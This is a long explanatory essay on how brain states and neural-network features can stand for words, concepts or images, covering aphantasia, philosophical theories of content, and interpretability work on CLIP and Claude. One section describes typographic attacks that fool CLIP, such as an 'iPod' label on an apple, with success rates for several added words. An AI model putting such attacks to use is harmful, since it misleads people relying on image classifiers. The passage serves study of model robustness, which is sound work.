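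When people with aphantasia tried to imagine a pattern, the activity was also on the unexpected side of the brain, the same side as the pattern. Normally, the right visual cortex responds when someone sees something on the left, and the same happens when most people imagine something there.

Researchers disagree about what this signal is. UNSW's announcement, *Mind blindness decoded* (2025), describes it as an unconscious image. Scholz, Monzel and Liu (2025), in *Absence of shared representation in the visual cortex challenges unconscious imagery*, object that imagery normally resembles perception in the brain, so a signal without that resemblance shouldn't count as imagery. Blomkvist (2025), in *Unconscious imagery in aphantasia?*, argues that if the signal is an unconscious image, it must either differ in content from the seen pattern or represent the same content in a different format.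 But philosophers proposed unconscious images to explain how people with aphantasia solve visual memory tasks, and an image could hardly help with these tasks unless it resembled what people had seen.

Blomkvist and Scholz's group have the stronger argument, although a failed transfer is not conclusive. Chang and colleagues also found a weaker response to seen patterns in aphantasia, which could make transfer harder to detect. The signal might not be visual. Someone who can't picture a striped patch could silently repeat its colour or the angle of its stripes, which could indirectly affect activity in V1. For the referent problem, this means that a decoder can identify what someone is trying to imagine without tracking anything like a perceptual image.

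People who report little imagery can still remember visual details. In *Working memory signals in early visual cortex*, researchers reconstructed remembered images from activity in early visual areas equally well in strong and weak imagers. So asking people how vividly they imagine things doesn't show whether their brains hold information about how things look. Phillips (2025) argues in *Aphantasia reimagined* that aphantasia is a general label for several different deficits. Experiments should therefore test each volunteer's imagery with more than a questionnaire. Chang's group did this with a task that measures whether imagining a pattern makes people more likely to see it afterwards.

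### Losing concepts and losing words

Brain damage can separate words from concepts more drastically than any choice of stimuli. In semantic dementia, the front of the temporal lobes wastes away and people gradually lose their knowledge of what things are. They may no longer recognise a picture of a camel, understand the word "camel", or know that camels live in deserts. In anomia, people know what a thing is but can't find its name. They may show how to use a comb but be unable to say "comb".

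People with anomia could help explain why a decoder transfers from pictures to printed words in healthy people. If it transfers because people silently name the pictures, transfer should fail in people with anomia for the things they can't name. If it transfers because pictures and words share a concept, it should still work for those things, as long as they understand the words when they read them. Semantic dementia is a less useful test because people who no longer know what a camel is usually can't name one either, so both explanations predict that transfer will fail.

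Even anomia is an imperfect test, because someone who can't say a name may still have part of it in mind, such as its first sound. A bilingual patient could help. *Selective deficit of second language* describes a speaker of Arabic and Hebrew in whom brain damage had mainly affected the second language. For such a patient, the pictures and concepts are the same in both languages but the names are harder to retrieve in one, so researchers could compare the languages within a single brain. They would first have to check that the decoder works on pictures alone, because damaged tissue produces weaker signals.

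### One word with two meanings

Synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" change the word but keep the concept and the image. They have the same weakness as translations, because someone who reads "couch" may also think of the word "sofa". Homonyms such as "bat" keep the word and change the concept and the image. Researchers have to control which meaning people think of, for example by having them read "bat" once after a story about caves and once after a story about baseball.

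Languages that share a script can have words that look the same but differ in meaning, as well as words that share both form and meaning. The characters for "hand" and "paper" together mean a letter in Japanese and toilet paper in Chinese. Hsieh and colleagues used both kinds of word, but they measured reaction times and the overall amount of brain activity and didn't train a decoder. A decoder could show whether the same characters produce similar brain activity in both languages, or whether the activity for each meaning resembles that for other words with a similar meaning.

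The story before a homonym creates a new problem, because the story itself may affect the brain signals. After reading about caves and night-time, people are probably already thinking about animals. Researchers can check this by following the same story with an unrelated word. If the decoder's output still matches the one for "bat", the story caused that output.

### An experiment that combines these contrasts

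The following design uses pictures, homonyms, two languages and people with aphantasia. It uses fMRI, because Correia's EEG results suggest that the effect in EEG may be too small. Take the word "bat", in the sense of the animal. The decoder never sees a picture of a bat. It learns instead to distinguish four other pictures:

- a baseball bat, which has the same name;
- a hedgehog, which is a similar kind of thing, a small mammal that comes out at night;
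- a half-open black umbrella, which looks rather like a bat;
- a cow, which is an animal but otherwise has little in common with a bat.

When someone then reads "bat", the decoder has to choose one of the four, and its choice shows what the word has in common with the pictures. Other people would rate the similarities beforehand, to check that the umbrella looks more like a bat than the hedgehog does. Words such as "crane" and "mouse" are unsuitable, because the machine and the computer device got their names from their resemblance to the animals.

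Three groups take part: English speakers with ordinary imagery, English speakers with aphantasia, and Mandarin speakers who know no English. The Mandarin names for the animal bat and a baseball bat sound nothing alike, so the two have no special connection for this group. The first group does the experiment a second time while repeating a meaningless syllable, which makes it harder to name things silently.

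| If the match comes from | English speakers | English speakers repeating a syllable | Mandarin speakers | English speakers with aphantasia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silent naming | baseball bat | baseball bat, but less often | no preference | baseball bat |
| a shared concept | hedgehog | hedgehog | hedgehog | hedgehog |
| imagery set off by the word | umbrella | umbrella | umbrella | no preference, or a weaker one |
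| a coarse attribute such as being an animal | hedgehog or cow | hedgehog or cow | hedgehog or cow | hedgehog or cow |

With 40 homonyms and four pictures for each, a decoder that guessed would pick the similar kind of thing ten times on average. If the results for different words are independent, it would do so at least 16 times in about 2.6% of experiments. The researchers would fix the voxels and all other settings in advance. They would also include ordinary words whose pictures the decoder has learned, because a lack of preference among the four pictures would be uninformative if the decoder can't transfer from pictures to words at all.

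A mixed result is quite likely. English speakers might produce both baseball bats and hedgehogs more often than chance, and repeating a syllable might remove only the baseball bats. This would mean that silent naming and a shared concept both contribute to the match, and the size of the drop would roughly show how much of the match depends on the name.

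## What makes an internal state stand for one thing rather than another?

The proposed experiment with bats treats the concept (the hedgehog) and the image (the umbrella) as alternatives. But some psychologists think that understanding the word "dog" partly consists of re-enacting the experience of seeing, hearing and touching dogs. If they are right, evidence for an image may also be evidence for a concept.

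### Concepts as re-enacted perception

Barsalou developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Perceptual symbol systems* (1999). When people look at a car, they attend to its wheels, doors and windows, and the brain stores a record of the neural activity involved in perceiving each one. Later it adds records of the sound of the engine and the feel of the pedals. Together the records form what Barsalou calls a simulator, which can partly reactivate them when no car is present. In his theory, the simulator is the concept of a car, and each reactivation is one way of thinking about cars.

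The stored records are patterns of neural activity, not mental pictures, and people needn't be aware of them. Barsalou can therefore answer Berkeley, who could only imagine triangles of some particular shape. A neuron can respond to a line whatever its length, and another might respond to a corner whatever its angle. Three detectors of each kind could together represent triangles in general, even if nobody can consciously picture a triangle without a particular shape.

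On Barsalou's account, thinking of a dog and imagining one use the same mechanisms, and imagery is mainly more conscious and more detailed. The concept and the image are then two ends of a scale, and a decoder that picks the hedgehog for some words and the umbrella for others may be tracking a single process. The word is still a separate candidate because, although people also store perceptual records of speech, re-enacting the sound of "dog" is different from re-enacting an encounter with the animal.

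Barsalou argues against the view that concepts are *amodal*, meaning that they belong to no particular sense. In amodal theories, the brain translates what people perceive into a separate code, in which the symbol for a chair resembles a chair no more than the word "chair" does. Barsalou objects that nobody has explained how the brain makes this translation. An amodal symbol for dogs would also need links to stored perceptions of dogs, or the person wouldn't know what it stood for, and then the perceptions seem to be enough without the symbol. He cites Glaser's review of experiments with pictures and words, which concluded that concepts have a perceptual character. He also points out that damage to visual areas impairs people's thinking about things they know mostly by sight, such as birds.

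Barsalou complains that amodal theories can explain any result after the fact, but his own theory has some of the same flexibility. He suggests that people who report no imagery re-enact perceptions unconsciously. In people with aphantasia, Chang and colleagues found no transfer between seen and imagined patterns in V1. This would count against his suggestion if the re-enactment had to happen in V1, but Barsalou could place it in later visual areas. He could also say that someone blind from birth understands the word "cloud" by re-enacting other experiences, such as damp air on the skin.

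### Abstract symbols, hubs and spokes

Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza take a position between these two. They accept that reading "hammer" often activates sensory and motor areas, but they doubt that the concept consists of this activity. Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but nobody thinks salivating was part of how they recognised it. Mahon and Caramazza think that concepts are abstract at the core, and that sensory and motor information fills them out on particular occasions. Someone who lost this information would still have the concept of a hammer, but a poorer one.

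In the hub-and-spoke model, separate areas (the spokes) store knowledge of how things look, sound and move, and all connect to a hub at the front of the temporal lobes. The hub is useful because information from one sense can mislead. For example, a light bulb is shaped roughly like a pear but belongs with lamps. The main evidence for the hub is that people with semantic dementia, which damages this region, lose knowledge across all the senses.

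Suppose a decoder trained on brain responses to drawings of dogs and other things also works on responses to their printed names, and that this isn't because people silently name the drawings. People who hold different views would describe this result differently.

| View | What the drawing and the word "dog" both evoke | Visual features in the shared activity |
|---|---|---|
| amodal concepts | the same abstract symbol | a side effect of activating the symbol |
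| Mahon and Caramazza | an abstract concept, with sensory detail | detail that enriches the concept |
| hub-and-spoke | activity in the hub and, through it, in the spokes | part of the concept, alongside the hub |
| Barsalou | a partial re-enactment of experiences with dogs | part of what the concept consists of |

The visual features that Dirani and Pylkkänen found in the activity shared by pictures and words therefore fit all four views.

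Barsalou agrees with supporters of a hub that association areas reactivate sensory areas. But he follows Antonio Damasio, who holds that association areas contain only instructions for reconstructing perceptions and no information of their own about what they reconstruct. Researchers could also use RSA to test whether a hub holds knowledge itself. If it does, its activity should be more similar for a light bulb and a lamp than for a light bulb and a pear.

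Barsalou's view is harder to test against Mahon and Caramazza's, because both predict that people would have trouble with questions such as "Is a banana curved?" if magnetic pulses disrupted their visual areas. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether to count this visual knowledge as part of the concept or as an addition to it, and a brain recording can't settle that.

We also can't tell what a state is about just from knowing whether it is more like a picture or a symbol. In Barsalou's example, a simple drawing of a skyscraper could stand for the Empire State Building, for skyscrapers in general, or for clothing made in New York, depending on how people use it.

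### One word, several translations

In philosophy, the *content* of a mental representation is what it stands for. In Quine's 1960 thought experiment, a linguist hears "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. This raises the question of whether the evidence can ever determine content.

The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "rabbit stage", a brief period in a rabbit's existence. Pointing doesn't show which is meant, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and at its present stage.

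A linguist could point first at the rabbit's ear and then at its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the speaker says yes, the answer favours "rabbit" over "rabbit part" only if the linguist translates the speaker's word for "same" as "is identical to", since an ear and a foot are different parts. If the linguist translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the answer fits "rabbit part" equally well. Quine argues that such adjustments can always protect a rival translation, and that no further fact makes one translation the correct one.

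Defenders of the word hypothesis can make similar adjustments. If brain activity matches between "sofa" and "couch", they can say that people reading one word silently thought of the other. If the match survives when people repeat a meaningless syllable, defenders can say that the naming was too automatic for the syllable to block it. But these adjustments can be tested, unlike the ones for rabbit parts. People who silently replace "couch" with "sofa" should respond faster to any words that rhyme with "sofa", and people who have never learned the word "sofa" shouldn't show the effect.

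Telling word from concept is therefore more like telling "white" from "rabbit", which further questions can do, than like telling "rabbit" from "rabbit part". The concept of a circle is still hard to separate from its image, because people know circles mostly by how they look.

### Cats, the word "cat" and a small dog at dusk

Fred Dretske tried to explain content through information. In his 1981 account, a state r carries the information that a cat is present only if

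P(cat | r, k) = 1 and P(cat | k) < 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows. The state has to guarantee the cat, and the receiver mustn't have known about the cat anyway. Smoke carries information about fire in the same way, as long as nothing else produces smoke.

Suppose a brain state is active 30 times in a week: 20 times when a person sees a cat, nine times when they read the word "cat", and once when they mistake a small dog at dusk for a cat. When the state is active, the probability of a cat is about 0.67, and the probability of a cat or the word "cat" is about 0.97. Only "a cat, the word 'cat' or a small dog at dusk" has a probability of 1, so that is all the information the state carries about its causes. If its content is this information, the state is never wrong, even when the person mistakes the dog for a cat.

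Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, because the content turns into a list joined by "or". Robert Cummins's chapter *Covariance II* presents it as a problem for what Fodor calls the crude causal theory, which says that a mental symbol stands for whatever reliably causes it. Such a list is unacceptable as the content because a representation must be able to be wrong. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, the belief that today is sunny is true or false partly because of what it is about.

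A mental state that stands for cats can occur when someone mistakes a dog for a cat or reads the word "cat", but only the first case is an error. A good theory has to explain both how the state can occur in error and how a word can properly evoke it without becoming part of its content.

Dretske's first solution was to fix content during a learning period, when a teacher corrects the learner's mistakes. But a dog seen at dusk during that period would have activated the state too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* dates Fodor's alternative, the asymmetric dependency theory, to 1987. Fodor accepts that cats, dogs at dusk and the word "cat" can all cause the state, but asks which of these connections depend on the others. If cats didn't activate the state, the word wouldn't either, because the word works by making people think of cats. But if English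 speakers adopted another word for cats, cats would still activate the state. The word's connection depends on the cats' connection and not the other way round, so the state means *cat*.

This gives a test for silent naming, as in the proposed experiment with people who have anomia. A state that stands for the word should instead depend on the name, so a picture of a cat should no longer activate it in someone who has lost the name "cat".

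But cats activate the state largely through their look. If the look no longer activated the state, many cats wouldn't either, which suggests that the state stands for the look. Fodor could reply that a cat can still activate it by miaowing. That helps when someone has several ways of recognising cats, but if someone knows an animal only from one photograph, the dependence does not clearly favour either the concept or the image.

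In most experiments on pictures and words, the volunteers see drawings and print but no real cats, so within the experiment the probability that a real cat is present, given the brain state, is zero. If the state still stands for cats, that must be because of how it works, or used to work, outside the laboratory.

### How far from the brain?

A cat reflects light, the light forms a pattern on the retina, and the pattern leads to activity in the visual cortex. The resulting brain state correlates with each of these steps, so it could stand for the animal, its appearance or the pattern on the retina. Philosophers call this the *distance problem*. Quine described the evidence for "gavagai" in terms of stimulation because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer from a speaker as a real one.

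Transfer between pictures and words helps narrow down what a state stands for. A drawing of a dog and the word "dog" produce very different patterns on the retina, so a state that both evoke doesn't stand for either pattern alone. It could still stand for "this pattern or that one", which brings back the disjunction problem.

Dretske suggested an answer in 1986. An animal that can learn keeps acquiring new signs of the same thing. A person may come to recognise dogs by a bark in the hall, a lead on a hook or the Dutch word "hond". No fixed list covers every pattern that may come to activate the person's internal state, but all of them have to do with dogs.

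The drawing, the bark and the lead can also all bring the word "dog" to mind, at least for an English speaker who silently names things. An open-ended list of causes is therefore good evidence that a state doesn't stand for something on the retina, but it doesn't show whether the state stands for the animal or for its name.

### What the state is for

Other philosophers start from biological function. A heart that fails to pump blood still has the function of pumping it, so functions allow for failure in a way that causes alone do not. Theories that explain content through function are called *teleosemantic*. Ruth Millikan's version has four steps:

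1. One mechanism produces the state and another uses it.
2. Both exist today because of what mechanisms like them did in the past.
3. The user did its job successfully only when the world was a certain way.
4. The state stands for the world's being that way, even on occasions when it isn't.

David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with the calls of monkeys. Suppose one monkey calls and the others climb a tree. Climbing helps when a leopard is near, so the call means that a leopard is near, even if a dog startled the caller. The call's meaning depends more on when the listeners' response is appropriate than on what usually causes the call. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain why Millikan doesn't rely on usual causes, using the example of a red face, which may be a sign of sunburn, exertion, overheating or embarrassment.

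Karen Neander looks instead at what the mechanism that produces a state has the function of responding to. A frog snaps at flies, and also at small dark pellets. On Millikan's theory, the frog's visual state stands for food, because snapping helped earlier frogs only when they caught something to eat. On Neander's, it stands for something small, dark and moving, because the visual system evolved to detect such things. She answers the distance problem by pointing out that the frog's brain responds to the retina as a means of responding to the object outside, and not the reverse. According to a review, *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, her book aims to explain only sensory and perceptual representations, so her theory could help to identify a perceptual image but not to show that a state is a concept.

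Natural selection has not had time to produce a brain mechanism for the printed word "dog", but an evolved learning mechanism can give new states functions of their own. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* makes a related point about tools. A screwdriver's general function is to drive screws, and someone who picks it up to drive a particular screw into a piece of wood gives it that further function.

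To apply the theory, researchers would need to know which processes use the decoded state and what makes those processes succeed. They could teach two groups of people about unfamiliar animals with made-up names, rewarding one group for spelling the names and the other for choosing the right food for each animal. A state that developed in the first group because it helped with spelling would stand for the word, while one that developed in the second because it helped people choose food for the right species would stand for the kind of animal. A state that only helped people match photographs might stand for the animal's appearance.

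Naming tasks may not show whether a state stands for a word or for the thing named. Calling something a dog is correct only if it is a dog, so on Millikan's theory a state that helps people name dogs may stand for the animal, even if the state is a silent word. To show that it stands for the word, researchers would have to look at tasks such as spelling and rhyming, where success depends only on the word.

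A more general objection is that the theory makes content depend on history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defines a thing's function by where it came from, not by what it can do now. If an exact copy of a person had come into existence by accident a moment ago, a decoder would work equally well on the copy, but the copy's brain states would have no history and so no functions or content. Millikan accepts this kind of consequence because she is offering a theory of functions, not an analysis of how people use the word. On this theory, neuroscientists could not determine content from any recording, however detailed, without evidence about the past.

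A state's history may not determine what it stands for either. Among the frog's ancestors, small dark moving things were usually food, so Millikan and Neander can disagree about which of the two the frog's state represents. A child often learns what dogs look like, what they are called and how they behave at the same time, and the same successes may have reinforced all three. There might then be no fact about whether a state's function concerned how dogs look or the kind of animal they are.

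### What makes behaviour succeed

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives evolution a smaller role. He begins with outcomes that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances, such as an animal finding its way home. A process such as natural selection or learning from feedback must also have stabilised the behaviour. Shea calls producing such an outcome a *task function*. Some states inside the system correlate with conditions in the world, or are related to one another in ways that mirror relations in the world. On his account, a state stands for the condition whose connection with it most directly explains why the system succeeds at its task.

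Suppose a zookeeper gives fruit to fruit bats and insects to hedgehogs. One of the keeper's brain states is active whenever a fruit bat is present, and it correlates with the animal's species, wing shape and name. The state helps the keeper choose the right food because it correlates with the species, which determines what the animal eats. Wing shape matters only because it indicates the species, and the name makes no difference to what the animal eats. If the keeper also gives fruit to a fruit bat with folded wings and to one with an unfamiliar name on its cage, the species best explains the keeper's success. If the task were a rhyming game instead, the name would best explain success.

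Researchers could test what an internal state stands for by recording it while people choose food for an animal and while they find rhymes for its name. They could then use cases where the animal's species, appearance and name conflict, and see which mistakes people make. Changing the state directly would be a better test. If people then got the rhymes wrong but still chose the right food, that would favour the view that the state stands for the word.

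Frances Egan objects that Shea's theory is less objective than it appears. Her two main charges, as Shea summarises them in an abstract of his reply to critics, are that his account includes a pragmatic element he hadn't recognised and that it leaves content with nothing to explain. The zookeeper example partly supports the first charge. One could describe the keeper's task as feeding fruit bats or as giving fruit to animals with large leathery wings. Both descriptions may fit every success within the zoo, but they give the state different contents. Shea can ask which description explains success in more circumstances, but that probably won't settle every case.

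Many decoding experiments are hard to describe in Shea's terms because the volunteers have little to succeed or fail at. They may only lie in a scanner and look at a hundred words. The relevant task functions then have to come from everyday life, where people use the same knowledge of dogs to name, recognise, feed and avoid them. A state that contributes to all of these activities could have several contents at once.

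### Content as the scientist's gloss

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, draws a different conclusion from these difficulties. She is a realist about *vehicles*, the physical states that carry representations, but takes a pragmatic view of their content. A theory in neuroscience describes which states occur, what causes them and what they cause. When scientists add that a state represents an edge, this is what Egan calls a gloss on the causal account. She says in her precis of *Deflating Mental Representation* that the gloss is useful partly because it lets people judge whether a state is accurate. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, presents the position as an alternative to both realism about content and fictionalism, the view that talk of representations is a useful fiction.

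A brain state usually varies with many things in the world. Heemskerk gives the example of a state in the fusiform gyrus that could be described as representing a face. On Egan's view, scientists choose "face" from everything that varies with the state because it suits what they want to explain. Egan concludes that this choice isn't part of the theory itself, because it depends partly on the scientists' interests.

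Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, think that these two halves of her view fit together badly. Decoding shows why one might worry, because the pattern a decoder finds depends on how researchers label the trials. If the labels depend on the researchers' interests, so does the choice of which pattern to call a vehicle, although the neural activity itself does not.

Mace and Roskies also suspect that Egan calls content a gloss to avoid having to explain it in physical terms. Egan rejects this in her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, saying that scientists' interests add to the objective facts that help determine content and don't replace them. So scientists can't attach any label they like. If a state responds in the same way to the animal bat and the baseball bat, but differently to "sofa" and "couch", describing it as a concept would be misleading whatever the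 scientists' interests.

Heemskerk's own rule ties content to what later brain areas can decode, which leaves less room to choose what a state represents. Under this rule, those areas determine whether the fusiform state represents a face or just an oval with two dark spots. Egan could accept this as part of the causal account and still deny that it picks out a single content, especially if several areas use the same signal in different ways.

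The experiments with homonyms, translations and people with aphantasia are therefore worth doing on Egan's view too, because they show what the state responds to and what depends on it. Suppose they were finished and everyone agreed that the state responds alike to "dog", its translations and drawings of dogs, contains some visual detail, and helps people decide what to feed a dog. One researcher might still call it a concept with visual parts, and another an image that people use for thinking. Egan would say they disagree about the gloss and that there is no further fact for an experiment to find.

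## Does a feature in a neural network track a word or a concept?

To find out what a brain state responds to and what it does, researchers would ideally record every neuron and change the state at will. They can do both in an artificial neural network. The question of whether a state tracks a word, a concept or an image arises there too, because some networks have internal states that respond to a photograph of a spider, a drawing of one and the written word "spider".

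### Units, directions and learned features

An artificial neural network consists of layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes a new list to the next layer. A *unit*, or artificial neuron, is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a particular input.

A network can also carry information in a combination of units. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, often recognises photographs taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI, which built it, found no unit for the city. The information may lie in a *direction*, a weighted sum of many units. For example, one unit might output 4 for Los Angeles, 3 for San Francisco and 0 for Lisbon, while another outputs 0, 3 and 4 for the same cities. Neither unit responds most strongly to San Francisco, but their sum is 6 for San Francisco and only 4 for each of the other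 cities.

To find such directions without choosing labels first, researchers can train a second network to write the activity h for any input as a sum of a few directions from a long list,

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …,

where most of the a's are zero. Each v is a *learned feature*. Someone still has to look at the inputs that activate a feature and guess what they have in common.

### Spider-Man, spiders and the word "spider"

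CLIP has one part that turns images into lists of numbers and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained it on images and text from the internet so that an image and its caption produce similar lists. To classify a photograph, a user supplies some labels, and CLIP picks the one whose list is most similar to the photograph's.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied the image side, which receives words only as pictures of text. One unit responded to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic-book drawings and to the written word "spider". They compared it to the human neuron that responded to Halle Berry's face and name. They could interpret 76% of a random sample of 50 units. A further 18% responded to several unrelated things, and they could not make sense of the remaining 6%.

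CLIP's training has an effect similar to silent naming. The image side learned to produce numbers that match those for the image's caption, and captions often name what is in the picture. A unit could therefore respond to both a photograph of a spider and the written word "spider" because both make that word likely in the caption.

Some units clearly respond to more than a name. A unit for yellow also responds to the written words "banana" and "lemon". A unit for Donald Trump responds weakly to pictures of Mike Pence, his vice president, though more than 90% of the images that activate it most strongly have to do with Trump. Goh and colleagues worry that the term "concept neurons" would lead people to read too much into such units, and instead compare the units to topics, which cover things that tend to come up together.

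Other results show the influence of spelling. One unit responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, though this may be a coincidence. Goh and colleagues also gave pictures of single words to CLIP and looked for the words that produced the most similar activity. For "France", the closest were "French", "Francis" and "Paris". "Paris" is related in meaning, "Francis" mainly in spelling, and "French" in both.

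### An apple labelled "iPod"

If the same units in CLIP respond to a thing and to its written name, putting the wrong name on a thing might make CLIP misclassify it. In the best-known demonstration, the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP was also more confident in this answer than in its answer for the unlabeled apple. When the researchers printed "iPod" eight times over a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%.

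Goh and colleagues measured how often this works on 1,000 photographs, using a linear classifier trained on CLIP's image activity. The added text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels.

| Text added to the photograph | Intended wrong answer | Success |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

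This resembles cross-decoding, since a classifier that learned from photographs also responds to writing. The word "meow" doesn't look like a Siamese cat or name one, so a match with the name can't explain the result, which may come from an association between cats and the sound they make. The researchers found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for units that respond strongly to particular text, so an ordinary word would probably work less often.

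The choice of labels may be part of the problem. If a user offers CLIP only "apple" and "iPod", neither label fully describes an apple with a note on it. People who used labels that mentioned the note got far fewer errors.

### Separating spelling from things

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, first tested whether the image side of CLIP connects written words with what they mean. They gave it photographs and pictures of category names, such as the printed word "playground", and matched each photograph with the most similar name. The match was correct for 15.6% of photographs in a set of 365 kinds of place, where guessing would give about 0.3%, and for 10.6% in a set of 1,000 kinds of object, where guessing would give about 0.1%. CLIP could also match pictures of random letter strings to the same strings typed as text, which suggests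 that it can process letters even when they have no meaning.

The researchers then looked for directions that carry spelling. They trained a table of weights W that turns CLIP's 512 numbers into a shorter list, rewarding it when pictures of text matched the same text and penalising it when photographs matched their labels. They also added the penalty

‖I − WWᵀ‖,

which is zero when the rows of W are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. This keeps W from distorting the space that CLIP learned. A second table, trained with the rewards and penalties reversed, was meant to ignore spelling and keep the things in the picture.

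| Test | CLIP | Spelling kept (64 numbers) | Spelling removed (256 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| label a photograph | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| label a photograph with unrelated text on it | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| match a picture of a real word to its text | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| match a picture of random letters to its text | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |

Removing spelling raised accuracy on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels from 49.4% to 77.2%, but lowered accuracy on photographs without text by about six percentage points.

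The two abilities therefore separate quite well. But the training for the second table penalised matches between an image and the text on it, so it would also have removed anything the written word's meaning contributed. The result also doesn't show whether the remaining numbers track concepts or appearance. One test would be to check whether they place a photograph of a bat closer to one of a hedgehog or one of a half-open umbrella.

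Materzyńska and colleagues cite an experiment by Lemesle and colleagues, who found evidence that vision and language don't share a representation of meaning in CLIP. That evidence fits the result of Materzyńska and colleagues better than it fits the success of "meow" and "trash". Perhaps CLIP links words to things mostly through associations.

Later researchers have used mirror images to separate text from objects, because flipping a picture changes CLIP's response to text but hardly changes its response to an object. Written labels still mislead newer systems that combine an image encoder with a large language model, though less so when the language model is larger.

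### Copying activity from one translation into another

A language model receives text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It keeps a list of numbers at each token's position, and every layer updates that list. In *activation patching*, researchers copy some of these numbers from one run of the model into another and check how the output changes.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model represents a concept separately from the language of its answer. For example, the model might translate the German word for "book" into Italian in one run and the French word for "lemon" into Chinese in another. The researchers copy the activity at the last token from the first run into the second, which can have four results.

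| Answer after copying | What the copied activity changed |
|---|---|
| Chinese word for "lemon" | nothing |
| Italian word for "lemon" | only the language |
| Chinese word for "book" | only the concept |
| Italian word for "book" | both |

They repeated this at each layer for 200 pairs of prompts and measured the probability of each answer. The activity determined the output language at an earlier layer than it determined the concept. They could change either one without the other by choosing what to copy. Copying the average activity from prompts in several languages improved the translations, which would be surprising if each language had a separate code for the concept.

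The experiment is more informative than decoding across languages, because it shows that the model uses the copied activity to produce its answer. That activity doesn't represent the Italian word, since the model can go on to produce the Chinese one. But it might still represent the English word "book", which the model then translates. Averaging over languages doesn't exclude this, because the activity for each language could represent the same English word. Silent translation in bilingual people poses the same problem.

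Researchers could test this with distinctions that English lacks. German uses *wissen* for knowing a fact and *kennen* for knowing a person, and French likewise uses *savoir* and *connaître*, but English uses "know" for both. If activity copied from a prompt with *kennen* reliably produces *connaître* in French, the activity must carry more than the English word.

### English words behind a Chinese answer

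Newer experiments make the English explanation more plausible. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, studied the company's Claude models. They developed the Jacobian lens, which finds one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary.

The idea is to change the activity at some layer very slightly and measure how this affects the last layer, both at the same position and at later ones. If h is the activity at layer ℓ and position t, the researchers compute

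J = average of ∂h(last layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over 1,000 prompts and all positions t′ from t onwards. They combine J with the model's own rule for turning the last layer into token scores. This gives the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output a token such as "spider" now or later. To read the activity at some point, they check which token directions it matches best.

In one experiment, the model got a question in Chinese asking for the opposite of "small", and it correctly answered with the Chinese word for "big". In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. The researchers then swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer". If c₁ is how strongly the activity contains the first direction v₁, and c₂ how strongly it contains the second, the swap is

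h′ = h + (c₂ − c₁)v₁ + (c₁ − c₂)v₂.

If the value for "big" is 4 and the value for "long" is 1, the swap makes them 1 and 4 and changes nothing else. After the swap, the model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model "thinks in English" in some sense, and cite earlier work by Wendler and colleagues that found similar English intermediates. However, the label "big" comes from the lens, which can only return tokens and would return one even if the direction stood for size in general. If most of the model's training text is in English, the closest token would often be an English one. The swap shows that the model uses a direction closely linked to the English word, but that direction could represent either the word itself or a concept that the model most often expresses with it.

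Anthropic's earlier work also included multilingual circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, according to *J-Space* (2026), a community article about the new lens. The lens can also pick out words for things that aren't text. Gurnee and colleagues report that it revealed the model recognising an image of a face. But because the lens outputs only tokens, it can't show whether the model also represents how the face looks.

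### Are these words about to be said?

The lens picks out whatever makes a token more likely. In the last few layers, it mostly detects words the model is about to output, but several experiments suggest that it does more than that in the middle layers.

The researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. The same kind of swap on 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on the smallest model and 70% on two larger ones.

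A concept should also be useful for many purposes. The researchers swapped "France" for "China" in questions about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the right answers for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for numbers.

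These results show that the directions encode more than a tendency to output a token. They are weaker evidence that the directions represent concepts rather than words. An internal representation of the word "China" could also lead the model to Beijing, Chinese and Asia, because the model has learned facts about China from text that contains its name.

Spelling and rhyming tasks are more useful for telling whether a feature tracks a word or a concept. Given the first line of a couplet ending in "night", the model planned to end the second line with "fight". After the researchers replaced the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the model wrote "morning light" instead of "coming fight". The "light" direction evidently helped the model produce a rhyme and also choose "morning", which depends on what "light" means.

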